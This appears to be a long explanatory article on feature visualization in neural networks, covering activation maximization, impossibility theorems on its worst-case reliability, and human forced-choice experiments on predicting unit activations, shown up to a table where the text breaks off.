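# Why feature visualizations help people understand neural networks despite having no worst-case guarantee

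## Feature visualizations and the puzzle they raise

A feature visualization is a synthetic image designed to activate one chosen part of a neural network as strongly as possible. Researchers use these images to work out what that part responds to. If the image fills up with fur, the part probably has something to do with fur. The technique dates from 2009 and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace its modern form partly to a series of feature visualization studies in the online journal *Distill*. The researchers behind those studies argued that networks contain features a person can recognize.

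Researchers disagree about how much to rely on these images. Mathematical arguments count against the method while experimental evidence supports it, and both appear to be sound.

### Units and activations

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that take in a picture and return a category such as "airplane" or "cat". They are usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. GoogLeNet, also known as Inception V1, is the network that appears most often in this literature.

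A classifier of this kind passes the image through a stack of layers, each of which computes a large set of numbers from the previous layer's numbers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid of responses for one filter is a channel. Other layers contain single neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Researchers call either a channel or a neuron a "unit". A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. For a channel, this is usually the average over its grid.

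A unit is therefore a function that takes an image and returns one number. GoogLeNet, a small network by later standards, has roughly seven thousand units (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*). Nobody can test each unit on every possible image, so researchers want a short description of each unit. A feature visualization is one candidate for that description.

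### How activation maximization works

The standard way to make a feature visualization is activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced. They posed it as an optimization problem. Write h(θ, x) for the activation of a chosen unit, where x is the image and θ stands for all the network's weights. The task is to find

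x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

The goal is to find the image of a fixed overall size ρ that activates the unit most. Without the size limit, the search could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger.

Ordinary training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes activation maximization as the same process reversed, with the weights fixed and the image adjusted. Erhan and colleagues began with random noise, drawing each pixel independently between 0 and 1. They computed the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the activation. They moved the image a small step along the gradient, rescaled it to the average size of the images in the dataset, and repeated these steps until the activation had nearly stopped rising.

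The result is easy to interpret for a unit in the first layer. The unit takes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the image that maximizes it is a scaled copy of its weights. Deeper units are not linear, so the search could end at a different image each time. Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine different noise images per unit, on networks trained on small pictures of handwritten digits or on 12×12-pixel patches of natural photographs, and were surprised that most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern.

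On large modern classifiers the plain recipe fails. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, reported that it yields images full of fine, meaningless ripples to which the network nonetheless responds strongly. They related these to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly so that a network misreads them. Much of the work between 2009 and 2017 went into suppressing the ripples, and two remedies became common:

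- Penalties on fine detail. The procedure subtracts points for large differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image a little at every step. This removes noise, but it also discourages real edges.
- Random transformations. Before each step the procedure shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so that only patterns which survive small movements can build up.

The 2017 recipe, which later experiments largely adopted, combined several of these ideas. At every step the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It also represented the image as a sum of rescaled waves instead of a grid of pixels and decorrelated the colours, which reduced the ripples further. It stopped after 2,560 steps, but there is no principled stopping point. Zimmermann and colleagues had to make comparable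 images for several networks, so they stopped each run according to how high the activation had climbed.

The same procedure can also produce an image that minimizes the activation, and many studies show people both kinds. The added penalties and transformations introduce assumptions about what images look like, so the final image is not purely the result of maximizing the unit's activation.

### The alternative: natural exemplars

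A much simpler way to describe a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that produce the unit's most extreme activations. These photographs are called natural exemplars. Erhan and colleagues considered this option first and saw two difficulties with it. Researchers have to decide how many photographs to keep, and then work out what those photographs have in common, even though only a corner of each one may affect the unit.

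Natural exemplars are real images of the kind the network handles in use, and a dataset can supply them from the whole range of a unit's activations, while optimization generally gives only the extremes. Synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, still treat the choice as a trade-off. A search through photographs can find only what the dataset contains, which may excite the unit weakly, whereas an optimized image excites it strongly but may look like nothing in nature.

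### What proponents hoped for

Erhan and colleagues originally suggested only that the pattern to which a unit responds most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". But when they enlarged the photographic patches from 12×12 to 20×20 pixels, their search for that pattern no longer settled on a single answer. They thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a deep unit for even larger images.

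Olah and colleagues had a more ambitious main argument for optimizing an image instead of looking through a dataset. They wrote that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Suppose every photograph that excites a unit shows a dog on a lawn. We can't tell from the photographs alone whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. Optimization starts from noise, which contains neither, so whatever appears in the image should be there because it raised the activation.

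The argument is good, but the remedies for ripples weaken it. Olah and colleagues noted that pushing the image harder towards realism increases the risk of letting misleading correlations back in. The claim is also testable. The later study *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* is based on the reasoning that people who gain causal insight from a visualization should be able to predict the effect of an intervention, such as how the activation changes when a grey square covers the dog's head.

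Olah and colleagues warned, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." They saw it as one building block among several, and their article includes examples of how a visualization can mislead. One visualization showed eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might have concluded that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several deliberately different visualizations for the same unit, some had no eyes, but all of them shared the texture of the fur. Photographs from the dataset that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers now call such units polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of input.

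Much of the field has since moved away from studying single units because they can be polysemantic. For example, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied features extracted with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity in terms of a larger set of more specific features. They showed each participant a synthetic visualization together with nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active. Scores from such a study cannot isolate what the synthetic image contributed, although showing all of these together may well be the sensible way to use visualizations. The cleanest evidence of the synthetic image's contribution still comes from older experiments on single units.

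Researchers had been refining the look of feature visualizations for more than a decade before anyone measured whether the images helped people predict the behavior of units inside a network. By then, according to *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), people had proposed using the visualizations to debug networks and to test AI products, and neuroscientists had adopted the technique.

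### The forced-choice task and the puzzle

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the experiment that most later work copies. A participant sees a set of reference images that serve as the explanation of one unit, usually nine that excite it very strongly and nine that give it its lowest activations. The reference images may be synthetic visualizations or natural exemplars. Between the two sets are two new photographs, the query images, and the participant must pick the one that excites the unit more. This is a two-alternative forced choice, so a participant who guesses will be right half the time.

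Participants have to make a prediction, so the task is a fairer test than asking them whether a visualization makes sense. Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking the two query photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's range, because they wanted an upper bound on how helpful the images could be. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images.

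This result seems at odds with the theorems that Geirhos and colleagues later proved. The puzzle is that a feature visualization guarantees almost nothing about how a unit responds to any other image, yet people who see one predict those responses better than chance.

There are four possible explanations, and more than one may be true. People and networks may respond to many of the same image features, so a person who sees fur in the visualization is right to look for fur in the photographs. Real photographs and ordinary training may produce units that behave far more regularly than the functions in the proofs. The visualizations may carry more information than the location of a maximum, because the penalties and transformations steer them towards natural-looking patterns. Finally, the tests may be so easy that participants can pass them with very little understanding of the unit.

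### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about whether feature visualization "works" tend to mix up three questions, and each one calls for its own kind of evidence.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that feature visualization has no worst-case guarantee, except for functions that are very simple or that change very slowly. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for every function in a stated class, so a single counterexample is enough to rule it out, even if that counterexample is rare in practice.

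Whether feature visualizations usually work can be answered only for specified networks, units, query images and viewers. A forced-choice experiment gives an answer for one such combination. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case proofs don't show how often visualizations mislead in practice. They leave open how often training on real data produces misleading units, because a theoretical answer would require a detailed account of which functions training tends to produce, and nobody had one.

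Barez and colleagues distinguish between behavioural and mechanistic understanding. Behavioural study looks at pairs of inputs and outputs and treats the system as a black box, while mechanistic study examines the internal computations that produce the output. A participant in the forced-choice task treats the unit as a black box, even though it lies inside the network. She can learn that it responds to stripes, and predict it well, without knowing which earlier units feed into it or how they combine.

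There is some direct evidence that visualizations can help people predict a unit's activations without showing how the network produces them. Geirhos and colleagues took units in the last layer of Inception V1, each of which corresponds to a known category, and compared how the rest of the network processed photographs and visualizations of the same category. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activity produced by a cat visualization was no more similar to the activity produced by cat photographs than that produced by unrelated photographs was, and the similarity rose only in the last third. They concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is strong for a study of ten categories and one visualization method, and participants in the forced-choice experiments judged units in intermediate layers, not the last one.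 Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high forced-choice score as evidence about how the network arrives at its activations.

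## What the impossibility theorems prove

Making a feature visualization means searching for the highest point of a function, which reveals very little about the rest of the function. Geirhos and colleagues built their theory on this observation. They showed that a viewer who has a unit's visualization and some background knowledge about the unit can be sure of almost nothing, unless the background knowledge is so strong that the unit was already well understood.

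### What "unreliable" means

Geirhos and colleagues give two different definitions of unreliability. Under their verbal definition, a visualization method is unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Under their formal definition, it is unreliable if two units have the same visualization but behave differently.

Both failures are possible. Researchers have built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to their behaviour on natural images, with little change in accuracy. The theorems are about the failure in the symbolic definition, where one picture fits several units and the viewer cannot tell which of them is in the network.

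### Visualizations and decoders

Treat an image as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit as a function f that turns such a list into an activation, also between 0 and 1. The visualization of f is then

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max),

where x_min and x_max are the images with the lowest and highest activation, and f_min and f_max are those two activations. This is generous to the viewer, because a real search finds these images only approximately. It also leaves out the penalties and random transformations that practitioners add to the search.

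A decoder D is any rule that takes these four items and returns a predicted activation for every possible image. A person who looks at the picture and forms an expectation is a decoder, and so is a computer program with unlimited time. The theorems apply to every decoder, so they would still hold with better training or a cleverer viewer.

The last ingredient is a measure of error. Geirhos and colleagues use the largest gap between prediction and truth at any single image:

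‖f − D(Φ(f))‖ = the maximum over all images x of |f(x) − D(Φ(f))(x)|.

The first result sets a baseline that requires no insight at all.

*Proposition 1.* There is a decoder D such that, for every f, ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2.

This decoder ignores both images and always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max. Every activation lies between those two values, so the midpoint is never off by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no decoder can guarantee a smaller worst-case error.

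*Theorem 1.* For every decoder D and every function f in the class, some function f′ in the same class has the same visualization as f and satisfies ‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2.

The theorem holds for the class of all functions and for several narrower classes, including neural networks and functions that only increase or only decrease.

Theorem 1 proves that no decoder is reliable for the whole class of functions. Wherever a decoder succeeds, there is another function with an identical visualization on which it fails. A decoder can still predict a particular unit perfectly, because for any unit there is a decoder that always returns exactly that unit's function and is right about it by luck.

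### A counterexample with numbers

The proof needs only two functions. Take an image that consists of a single grey pixel with brightness x. Suppose the lowest activation is 0, at x = 0.2, and the highest is 1, at x = 0.8. Two functions that fit this visualization are:

- Function A stays at 0 until x = 0.5, climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.8, and stays there.
- Function B stays at 0 until x = 0.2, climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5, and stays there.

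At x = 0.5, A gives 0 and B gives 1. The decoder receives the same four items for A and B, so it has to make the same prediction p. Its two errors, the distances from p to 0 and from p to 1, add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5, which is half the range. The midpoint rule already guarantees an error no larger than that.

By the same argument, if two functions share a visualization, every decoder is wrong about at least one of them by at least half the largest distance between them. This argument is a standard tool in the mathematics of reconstructing functions from limited data. *Optimal recovery of operator sequences* (2021) includes a version and calls it "trivial yet effective". Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, survey the wider theory, in which an encoder reduces a function to a few measurements and a decoder tries to reconstruct the function from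 them. The smallest worst-case error that any decoder can achieve from given measurements is called the radius of information. The best strategy is to choose the middle of all the functions that fit the measurements. In these terms, Geirhos and colleagues treated activation maximization as an encoder and showed that, for many classes of functions, its radius of information is as large as possible.

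The example has a small flaw. A reaches its maximum at every brightness from 0.8 to 1, and B at every brightness from 0.5 to 1. Their minima also cover ranges of brightness. The visualizations are therefore identical only if the search happens to return 0.2 and 0.8 for both functions. A program that always returned the lowest brightness that gives the maximum would return 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, and the viewer could tell them apart.

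A slight tilt fixes this. Let both functions start at 0.01, fall to 0 at x = 0.2, reach 1 at x = 0.8 and end at 0.99. In between, let A pass through 0.01 at x = 0.5 and B through 0.99. Now each function has exactly one lowest and one highest point, and the visualizations are the same, but the functions still differ by 0.98 at x = 0.5. Every decoder is therefore off by at least 0.49 for one of them, and a smaller tilt brings this bound arbitrarily close to 0.5.

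The tilted functions fall, rise and fall again, so this repair does not work for functions that only rise. But if a rising function has just one minimum and one maximum, they must be at x = 0 and x = 1. Between these points, two such functions can differ by almost the whole range, so the conclusion still holds.

### Nearer the maximum or the minimum?

Predicting an exact activation is demanding, so Geirhos and colleagues also considered the much easier question of whether an image's activation is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum.

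*Theorem 2.* For every decoder D and every non-constant function f in the class, some function f′ in the same class has the same visualization as f, and D puts at least one image on the wrong side of the midpoint of f′.

A and B also prove this. At x = 0.5, one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so whichever side the decoder picks is wrong for one of them. This easier question resembles the forced-choice task of Borowski and colleagues, which was easier still because it used extreme query photographs.

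"At least one image" is a very strict standard. A and B are on opposite sides of the midpoint only when x is between 0.35 and 0.65. A decoder that outputs "nearer the maximum" whenever x is above 0.5 is therefore right for 85% of all brightness values, whichever function is the real one, but Theorem 2 still counts it as a failure.

### Which background knowledge helps

The remaining theorems cover a series of assumptions that a viewer might be able to make about a unit. A function is affine if it is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and piecewise affine if it consists of affine pieces.

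| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can they always predict the activation to within a small error? | Can they always tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | 1, 2 |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No | 1, 2 |
| The network minimizes expected loss on some data | No | No | 1, 2 |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known limit L | No | Only for small L | 4, 5 |
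| It is piecewise affine | No | No | 1, 2 |
| It only rises or only falls as inputs increase | No | No | 1, 2 |
| It is convex | No | No | 3, 2 |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | No | No | 6, 7 |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | 8 |

The two positive cases are nearly trivial. A constant function has the same value everywhere, so one activation determines it. An affine function of one input is a straight line, so two points determine it. In both cases the decoder is exactly right for every function in the class at every input.

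**Affine functions of several inputs.** The method fails even for a weighted sum because pixel values have limits. To maximize the sum when every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, the search sets each pixel with a positive weight to 1 and each pixel with a negative weight to 0. The resulting image shows the sign of every weight but not its size.

Suppose two units each take two pixels as input. One computes 0.9 times the first pixel plus 0.1 times the second, and the other has these weights swapped. Both have their minimum, 0, at the all-black image and their maximum, 1, at the all-white image, but when only the first pixel is white, one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The proof of Theorem 6 treats a minimum at the all-black image as a case where the viewer can recover the unit exactly, but these two units show that this is not always true. The theorem therefore understates the problem, though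 it is still true because it covers only units whose extremes lie at the two images with one black and one white pixel.

The viewer can recover a linear unit completely if the search limits the overall size of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, instead of limiting each pixel. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that affine functions become easier to predict without limits on each input, and that adding regularization to the search might have the same effect. So for affine units, the impossibility comes from how the search is set up as much as from the units themselves.

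A convex function never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph. This rules out many shapes, so Theorem 3 gives a weaker bound for convex functions, a quarter of the range instead of half. Suppose the minimum is 0 at x = 0.2 and the maximum is 1 at x = 1. One function could rise in a straight line between those two points, while another could stay at 0 until x = 0.6 and then rise in a straight line to 1. At x = 0.6 they differ by 0.5, so any decoder is off by at least 0.25 for one of them.

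The error can be forced well above a quarter. If the second function stays at 0 until x = 0.99, it is still convex and still has the same visualization, but the two functions now differ by almost 0.99 at that point, which forces an error of about 0.49. Knowing that a unit is convex therefore barely improves the guarantee.

**Lipschitz functions.** The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. It is the only assumption in the table where the amount of help depends on a value, in this case L. By Theorem 4, the viewer cannot beat the midpoint rule if L times the distance between x_min and x_max is at least twice the range of activations. In the single-pixel example, the distance is 0.6 and the range is 1, so the threshold is an L of about 3.33, the slope at which A and B climb. A function needs an L of at least about 1.67 to go from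 0 to 1 over that distance.

Between these values, the viewer gains some information about the activation. With L = 2, a function that equals 0 at x = 0.2 can be no higher than 0.4 at x = 0. A decoder that predicts the middle of the permitted range at each brightness is never off by more than 0.2. Theorem 4 as printed gives an unavoidable error of 0.4 here, because the published bound is missing a factor of one half that the proof requires. The viewer still cannot always tell whether the activation is closer to its minimum or its maximum, because at x = 0.5 it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

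Geirhos and colleagues measure the distance between two images by the largest change in any one pixel value. A unit escapes the bound in Theorem 4 only if crossing its full range requires changing some pixel by more than half the distance between x_min and x_max. Ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so few of their units are likely to meet this condition.

### What changes if errors are averaged

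The theorems cover two worst cases, the worst image for a given function and the worst function that fits a given visualization.

Much depends on measuring error at the worst image. A and B differ by 1 at x = 0.5, but by only 0.3 when averaged evenly over all brightness values. A decoder that predicts halfway between them is off by 0.15 on average, whichever function is real, while the midpoint rule is off by 0.425. Knowing that the unit is either A or B therefore greatly reduces the average error.

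The improvement isn't limited to this pair. Take every function that only rises and has its minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and its maximum of 1 at x = 0.8. Each of them must equal 0 everywhere below 0.2 and 1 everywhere above 0.8. The viewer therefore knows 40% of the function exactly. Predicting 0.5 for the rest gives an average error of at most 0.3, while the midpoint rule can be off by 0.5 on average. Theorem 1 is no longer true for rising functions if "largest error" becomes "average error". (The gain does depend on the flat stretches. It disappears for rising functions with their extremes at x = 0 and x = 1.)

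Geirhos and colleagues write that they chose the largest error "for simplicity" and that their results "could be extended to any other strictly convex loss". This is right if the new loss only changes the penalty for an error at a given image. With squared error, for example, every decoder still has a loss of at least 0.25 at x = 0.5 for either A or B. But the claim does not hold in general for losses that average over images. For a finite collection of images, the largest error is at most the average error times the number of images, and it can reach that limit. For functions on a continuous range, no constant bounds this ratio.

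Even averaged over all inputs, the error can be large when the viewer knows nothing about the function. One function might be close to 0 everywhere except for a narrow spike at x = 0.8, and another close to 1 everywhere except for a narrow dip at x = 0.2. The two can have the same visualization, but they differ by almost 1 nearly everywhere, so every decoder has an average error of nearly 0.5 or more on at least one of them.

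With many pixels, these spikes do not have to be steep. If L = 4, a full-height spike can fit into a cube with sides of 0.5. That cube contains at most a quarter of all two-pixel images and about a millionth of all twenty-pixel images.

An even average over all possible images mostly covers random noise, and nobody wants to predict how a unit responds to noise. The average over photographs is far more relevant, but the theorems don't determine it. It depends on whether trained units' responses to photographs resemble spikes and dips.

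The other worst case, over functions, is harder to relax. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) defines a method's average-case error using a probability distribution over the functions it might be applied to. For feature visualization, this would be a distribution over the units that training produces, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem.

### Does the theorem cover trained networks?

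One row of the table concerns networks that minimize expected loss. Training of this kind is usually called empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the function with the lowest average loss on the training data. A reader could easily conclude from this row that Theorem 1 applies to GoogLeNet as trained on ImageNet.

The definition is much looser than that. A network belongs to this class if it is the best possible predictor for any distribution of inputs and labels, however artificial. Such a distribution exists for every network f. In the proof, the inputs are uniform noise, and each input x gets the label 1 with probability f(x) and the label 0 otherwise. The best prediction for x is then the average label, f(x). "Networks that minimize expected loss on some data" therefore describes all networks, and the row adds no assumption to the one above it.

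The class also leaves out most of real training, including photographs, a finite dataset and the gradual adjustment of weights. It doesn't limit the size of the network, because the proof relies on a sufficiently large network being able to reproduce any piecewise affine function.

Geirhos and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not strange constructions that training could never produce. That is a fair point about A and B, which have only three straight pieces each. It shows that training could produce such functions, but not that training on photographs often does.

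Geirhos and colleagues note that the argument also extends to natural exemplars, because two simple functions can respond most strongly to the same five or ten images and still behave very differently, even on inputs close to those images. Replacing synthetic images with photographs, or showing nine images instead of one, therefore doesn't provide a guarantee. If people predict units better with one kind of reference image than with another, these theorems can't explain why.

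In a summary for the 2024 conference where they presented the work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommended using feature visualization to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them. This recommendation follows from the mathematics more directly than the summary's claim that visualizations cannot be used to understand black-box systems. A method without a guarantee can still suggest good hypotheses, but someone has to check them by other means.

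### Later results on other kinds of explanation

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) later found a similar dependence on background knowledge in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which covers explanations of single predictions on tabular data, such as why a model classified a particular patient as high-risk. They revised the paper in November 2026 and changed its title from the blunter "Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions".

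The definition of an informative explanation starts with a class of functions that the recipient considers possible. Once the recipient knows the model's prediction for one input, only the functions that agree with this prediction remain. On a random sample of other inputs, these functions could produce various patterns of outputs. The explanation may narrow the set of functions further, and it is informative if, with some positive probability, this rules out at least one of those patterns.

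This is a low bar, and Günther and colleagues showed that several popular methods fail to clear it when the class of functions is rich:

- A gradient shows how the output changes with tiny changes to the input. It is uninformative if the recipient knows only that the function is differentiable, and informative if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change.
- SHAP divides a prediction into contributions from the individual input features. It is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth.
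- A counterfactual is an input that receives a different classification. Merely finding one is uninformative for continuous functions. But if it is the nearest such input, then every closer input must have the original classification, and the explanation is informative for any of the classes they considered.

The proofs resemble the one with A and B. In a rich class, someone can alter a function in a tiny region to produce the required explanation without changing its outputs on the sample. Günther and colleagues also proved that, in the rich classes for which they had negative results, any finite number of explanations is no better than one. For anchors, a fourth method they studied, this result requires that the explanations not overlap.

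They did not study feature visualization, but their definition is easy to apply to it. Suppose a viewer already knows a unit's lowest and highest activations and then sees the two images that produce them. If the unit could be any continuous function, the images are uninformative, because the unit could still have any combination of activations within its range on a random sample of other images. Now suppose that inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the viewer knows that the activation never decreases along it. If the two images are at 0.2 and 0.8, they are informative, because the activation must be at its minimum below 0.2 and at its maximum above 0.8, which fixes it for 40% of all inputs. The definition uses random samples instead of the single worst input, so the lack of information in rich function classes is not just a result of how Geirhos and colleagues measured error.

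Günther and colleagues describe uninformative explanations as helpful heuristics for tasks like debugging, but as a problem in high-risk settings where people expect reliability. Their criterion counts only the functions a recipient can rule out with certainty. They leave it to future research to extend the criterion to recipients who rule out functions because they are improbable.

Two more general results concern whether an explanation can match a model perfectly. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than the model it describes must disagree with the model on some inputs. It also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in a limited region. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and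 complete faithfulness of the explanation to the model's behaviour. It recommends giving up complete faithfulness in many cases and explaining only the behaviour that matters for the application. Neither result determines how often a simple explanation is wrong.

Guarantees are possible when the goal is to be right about most images from a known source. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) proves such guarantees for methods that describe a unit with a verbal label such as "cat". These methods score how well each candidate label matches the unit's responses on a set of test images, and choose the label with the best score. If the images are drawn independently at random from a fixed distribution and the list of labels is finite, with high probability every label's measured score is close to its true score on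 that distribution.

When the score is the share of images on which unit and label agree, the gap is at most

√( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) ),

where |C| is the number of candidate labels, n is the number of images and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and a 5% risk, this comes to about 2.3 percentage points. The chosen label is then at most 4.6 points worse than the best one on the list.

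The bound requires no assumption about the shape of the unit's function, so it holds even if the function has spikes and dips. However, the best label on the list may still describe the unit poorly, and the guarantee no longer holds if the images come from a different distribution. Yan and colleagues analysed verbal labels, not synthetic images, but the statistical principle also applies to a person who makes predictions from a visualization. If she is right about a certain share of a large random sample of photographs, she will probably be right about a similar share of new photographs drawn in the same way.

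## How well people predict units from visualizations

The theorems don't establish how often people correctly predict how trained units respond to ordinary photographs. Researchers began to measure this in 2020, and how successful people seem depends heavily on how well they could have guessed without a visualization.

### Naming what a unit detects

The first quantitative test asked people to name what they saw in the images, not to predict anything. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied 3,299 of the units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They generated 100 synthetic images for each unit, using a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. They showed each unit's images in a ten-by-ten grid to five or six of 333 volunteers, who decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and,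 if so, named it.

At least 80% of the judges saw a common object for 59.3% of the units in the output layer, where each unit stands for a known category. The same was true for only 4.3% and 3.1% of the units in the two hidden layers. Among those hidden units, the name people gave matched the photograph that most activated the unit in only 34% of cases in one layer and 23% in the other.

These low figures show that few hidden units in AlexNet look like detectors of whole objects, but not that people learn nothing from the images. Volunteers were told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A unit that responds to stripes would therefore count as a failure, although anyone who noticed the stripes could predict its responses quite well.

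Gale and colleagues also showed that a name that fits a unit's strongest activations can be misleading. Of the 60 photographs that most strongly activated one hidden unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies. But of the 1,241 monarch photographs that the network classified correctly, 72 did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else, partly because fewer than two in every thousand photographs showed monarchs. Someone who called this unit a butterfly detector would predict its strongest activations very well and the rest much worse.

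### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested people's predictions with the forced-choice task that uses two query photographs. Their first experiment had only ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. Each participant judged 45 units of Inception V1 in three conditions: with synthetic reference images, with natural exemplars, and with no reference images. The researchers sampled 36 of the units at random from all depths of the network and picked the other nine because their visualizations looked easy to interpret.

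The query photographs came from a set of 50,000. One was always among the 20 that activated the unit least, and the other ranked between 91st and 110th by activation, counting from the highest. Participants had unlimited time and learned after every answer whether they had been right.

They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images (±4 points) and 92% with natural exemplars (±2 points). (These margins, like the later ones for human accuracy, are two standard errors.) Without reference images, they were correct close to 50% of the time. Natural exemplars also made people more confident, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. The researchers had included natural exemplars as a simple baseline and were surprised that the synthetic images did not beat it.

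The synthetic images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, which may have made the comparison unfair. The researchers tried stopping the optimization as soon as an image reached the activation level of a photograph, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly showed any meaningful features. They did not test those images on people.

The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of whom were familiar with convolutional networks. It covered 80 randomly sampled units and varied how many reference images people saw. With nine images from each end of the range, as in the first experiment, accuracy was 91% for natural exemplars and 72% for synthetic images.

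Borowski and colleagues treat this as a replication, and the ranking of the two kinds of image did hold. But the score for synthetic images fell from 82%, the figure people usually cite, to 72%, a drop of about three and a half times the standard error of the difference. The hand-picked units in the first experiment can't explain the whole drop. They made up a fifth of the total, so if people had scored 72% on the random units, even a perfect score on the hand-picked ones would have given an average of only about 78%. The paper offers no explanation.

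Participants did worse when they saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. They scored 73% with a photograph and 64% or 65% with a synthetic image (the text and the abstract differ by a point). Adding images helped in both conditions, but more with photographs.

Experts and lay people did not differ significantly, which is some evidence against the common worry that only specialists can read these images. A sample of 23 could easily miss a modest difference, though. People also did well on random units, so their success isn't explained by researchers showing only their most attractive examples. They did slightly better on hand-picked units, and the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the results for both kinds of reference image (p = 0.035). Hand-picking therefore probably helps a little.

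Accuracy varied a lot between units. All ten participants were right about some units with both kinds of reference image, and these units seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes. For the hardest unit in the synthetic condition, four of the ten were right, but nine were right when they saw photographs. Another unit showed the opposite pattern, with four right answers from photographs and nine from synthetic images. Ten answers are too few to say much about any one unit, but these cases suggest that neither kind of image is better for every unit.

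The researchers looked through individual trials to find out what people had relied on. Participants mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects. The researchers wrote that they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image", and for some trials they did not know how participants had done it. High accuracy in this task therefore does not mean that anyone, including its designers, can state what the unit responds to.

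A year later, largely the same team reported a much larger repetition of the experiment in an appendix to *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They recruited 260 crowdworkers online and tested nine of the original units. Half the crowdworkers saw natural exemplars and reached 84% accuracy, while the other half saw synthetic images and reached 65%. Both scores were lower than in the laboratory, and the drop was again larger for synthetic images. The crowdworkers had only two practice trials and nine main trials each, so they had much less chance to learn the task. The 65% figure may be more realistic for someone seeing synthetic images for the first time.

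### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The main experiment in that paper tested the claim that a synthetic image isolates what causes a unit to respond. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering about 16% of the picture. In one copy they placed the patch where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

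The researchers recruited 323 crowdworkers. The main results come from the 250 who passed all the quality checks, with 50 in each of five conditions, and from two of the researchers, who took the test themselves as experts. The test covered 18 units of Inception V1, two from each of nine depths. Participants saw nine strongly activating reference images, except in the last condition:

| Reference images | Accuracy of crowdworkers |
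|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% in the text, 68% in the abstract |
| Natural exemplars, a mixture of natural and synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

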